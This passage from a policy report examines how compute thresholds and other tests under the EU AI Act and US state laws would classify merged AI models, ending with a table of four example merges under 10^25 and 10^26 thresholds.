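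Broad scores can also miss a specific new skill. A mathematics model that learns Japanese through a merge might score about the same in all four areas if the tests are in English. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a second method that is better at detecting narrow changes. It compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions and adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

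Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of a set of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both models would be right on 49 per cent of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on 3 per cent, so they would agree on 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

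This result depends heavily on the choice of questions, and a merged model can answer differently without being more or less capable. The researchers prefer the broad scores for that reason, and because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform.

Testing every modified model would take considerable work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider substitutes such as the compute, money or data used for the change. They argue that experiments must first show that a substitute predicts changes in behaviour. The Commission adopted its one-third test, which is one such substitute, without that evidence. Compute looks especially unpromising for merges, because the same small amount of arithmetic can leave a model almost unchanged or ruin it. Researchers could instead test whether each parent model's share of the merge, or the distance the weights move, predicts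 the change in behaviour.

### Testing capabilities or counting users

Regulators could also classify models by their capabilities, regardless of how they were trained. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* describes a method that scores a model in the same four areas and combines the results into one measure of generality. A merged model would then be classified by its own scores, so regulators would not need to know its lineage. Executive Order 14409 applies the same idea to cyber capabilities. CERRE does not go that far, but criticises the AI Act's single-number compute thresholds as a significant departure from technological neutrality.

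Erben and colleagues object that capability tests are possible only once a model exists, which is too late for precautions during training. This objection hardly matters for a merge, which takes minutes. Their other objections still apply. Scores vary with the wording of the questions, most benchmarks cover narrow areas, and a model can fail a test despite having the ability. The last problem is the most serious for merges, because a tester may not think to look for a skill that neither parent had alone.

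Another of the six studies proposes counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Whether a merged model qualified would then depend on how many people used it, whatever models it was built from. But a regulator could count users only after release, and would struggle to count people who download the weights and run them on their own computers.

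### Duties tied to the developer

A law could instead apply to companies above a certain size or level of AI spending, and cover every advanced model they make. California and New York partly do this with a revenue test for their heaviest duties, but the test applies only to companies that already meet the compute test.

If the developer's size were the only test, a large AI company would have to assess the risks of its merges even if the parent models were small. It would not need to calculate total training compute or decide whether to count a shared base model twice. An individual who merged the same models would have no duties.

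A revenue test would suit a government that mainly wants to oversee the leading laboratories, and it would spare hobbyists. But it would not cover a dangerous merge that a small team makes from published weights. Revenue is also a crude measure, since the test would cover a retailer that merges two models for its own use but not a well-funded AI company with few sales. A test based on AI spending would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to define which spending counts.

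### Counting the compute used to run a model

Pistillo and Villalobos want compute thresholds to account for the extra compute a model uses when it reasons at length or generates many answers. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than is optimal can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. On that estimate, the merged model of 7 × 10^24 FLOP from the first worked example could perform like one trained with 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

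A rule would have to use the compute for each answer, not the total for all users, because adding that total to the model's count would measure how much people use the model rather than what it can do. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to process 1,000 tokens, so 50 billion ordinary answers of that length would take as much compute as the merged model's training.

Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out of thresholds aimed at developers, because the people who run the model decide how much to use. This is a particular problem with merged models, because people often download and run them privately, and whoever made the merge may not know how much compute those users consume.

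Ansari accepts training thresholds as a first check but argues for separate rules on running models. He assesses twenty possible measures, fifteen of which rely on technology already in commercial use. His ratings are based on large commercial providers, though, and he treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage. Rules on running models would also not clarify how to count the training compute of a merged model's parents.

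### The review of the EU's 10^25 threshold

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can change the 10^25 figure or add further thresholds by delegated act. A delegated act amends parts of a law without the full legislative procedure.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

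The following month, Erben and colleagues recommended in their study that the threshold be raised to 10^26. They argued that 10^25 would include many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the threshold should identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their projections of the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

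Steady improvements in training methods are an argument for lowering the threshold instead. Erben and colleagues accept this argument but would rely on the Commission's power to designate smaller models individually. The Commission would then have to find capable merges itself.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in December 2026.

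The table shows what a tenfold increase would do to four merges, counting each training run once.

| Merge of two parents | Merged total | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base of 5 × 10^24, each fine-tuned with 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 | Nothing above | Nothing above |
| Unrelated, 6 × 10^24 each | 1.2 × 10^25 | Only the merge above | Nothing above |
| Shared base of 5 × 10^25, each fine-tuned with 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | Merge and both parents above | Nothing above |
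| Unrelated, 6 × 10^25 each | 1.2 × 10^26 | Merge and both parents above | Only the merge above |

If the threshold rose to 10^26, the second and third merges would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Neither would the parents of the fourth merge, though the merge itself still would. At present, the companies that trained those parents must assess their risks, so someone who merges them can start with models that have known test results. Under the higher threshold, the person making the merge could be the first one required to assess risks. The dispute over double counting would also continue, because counting the shared base twice would put the third merge at 1.2 × 10^26, above the new threshold.
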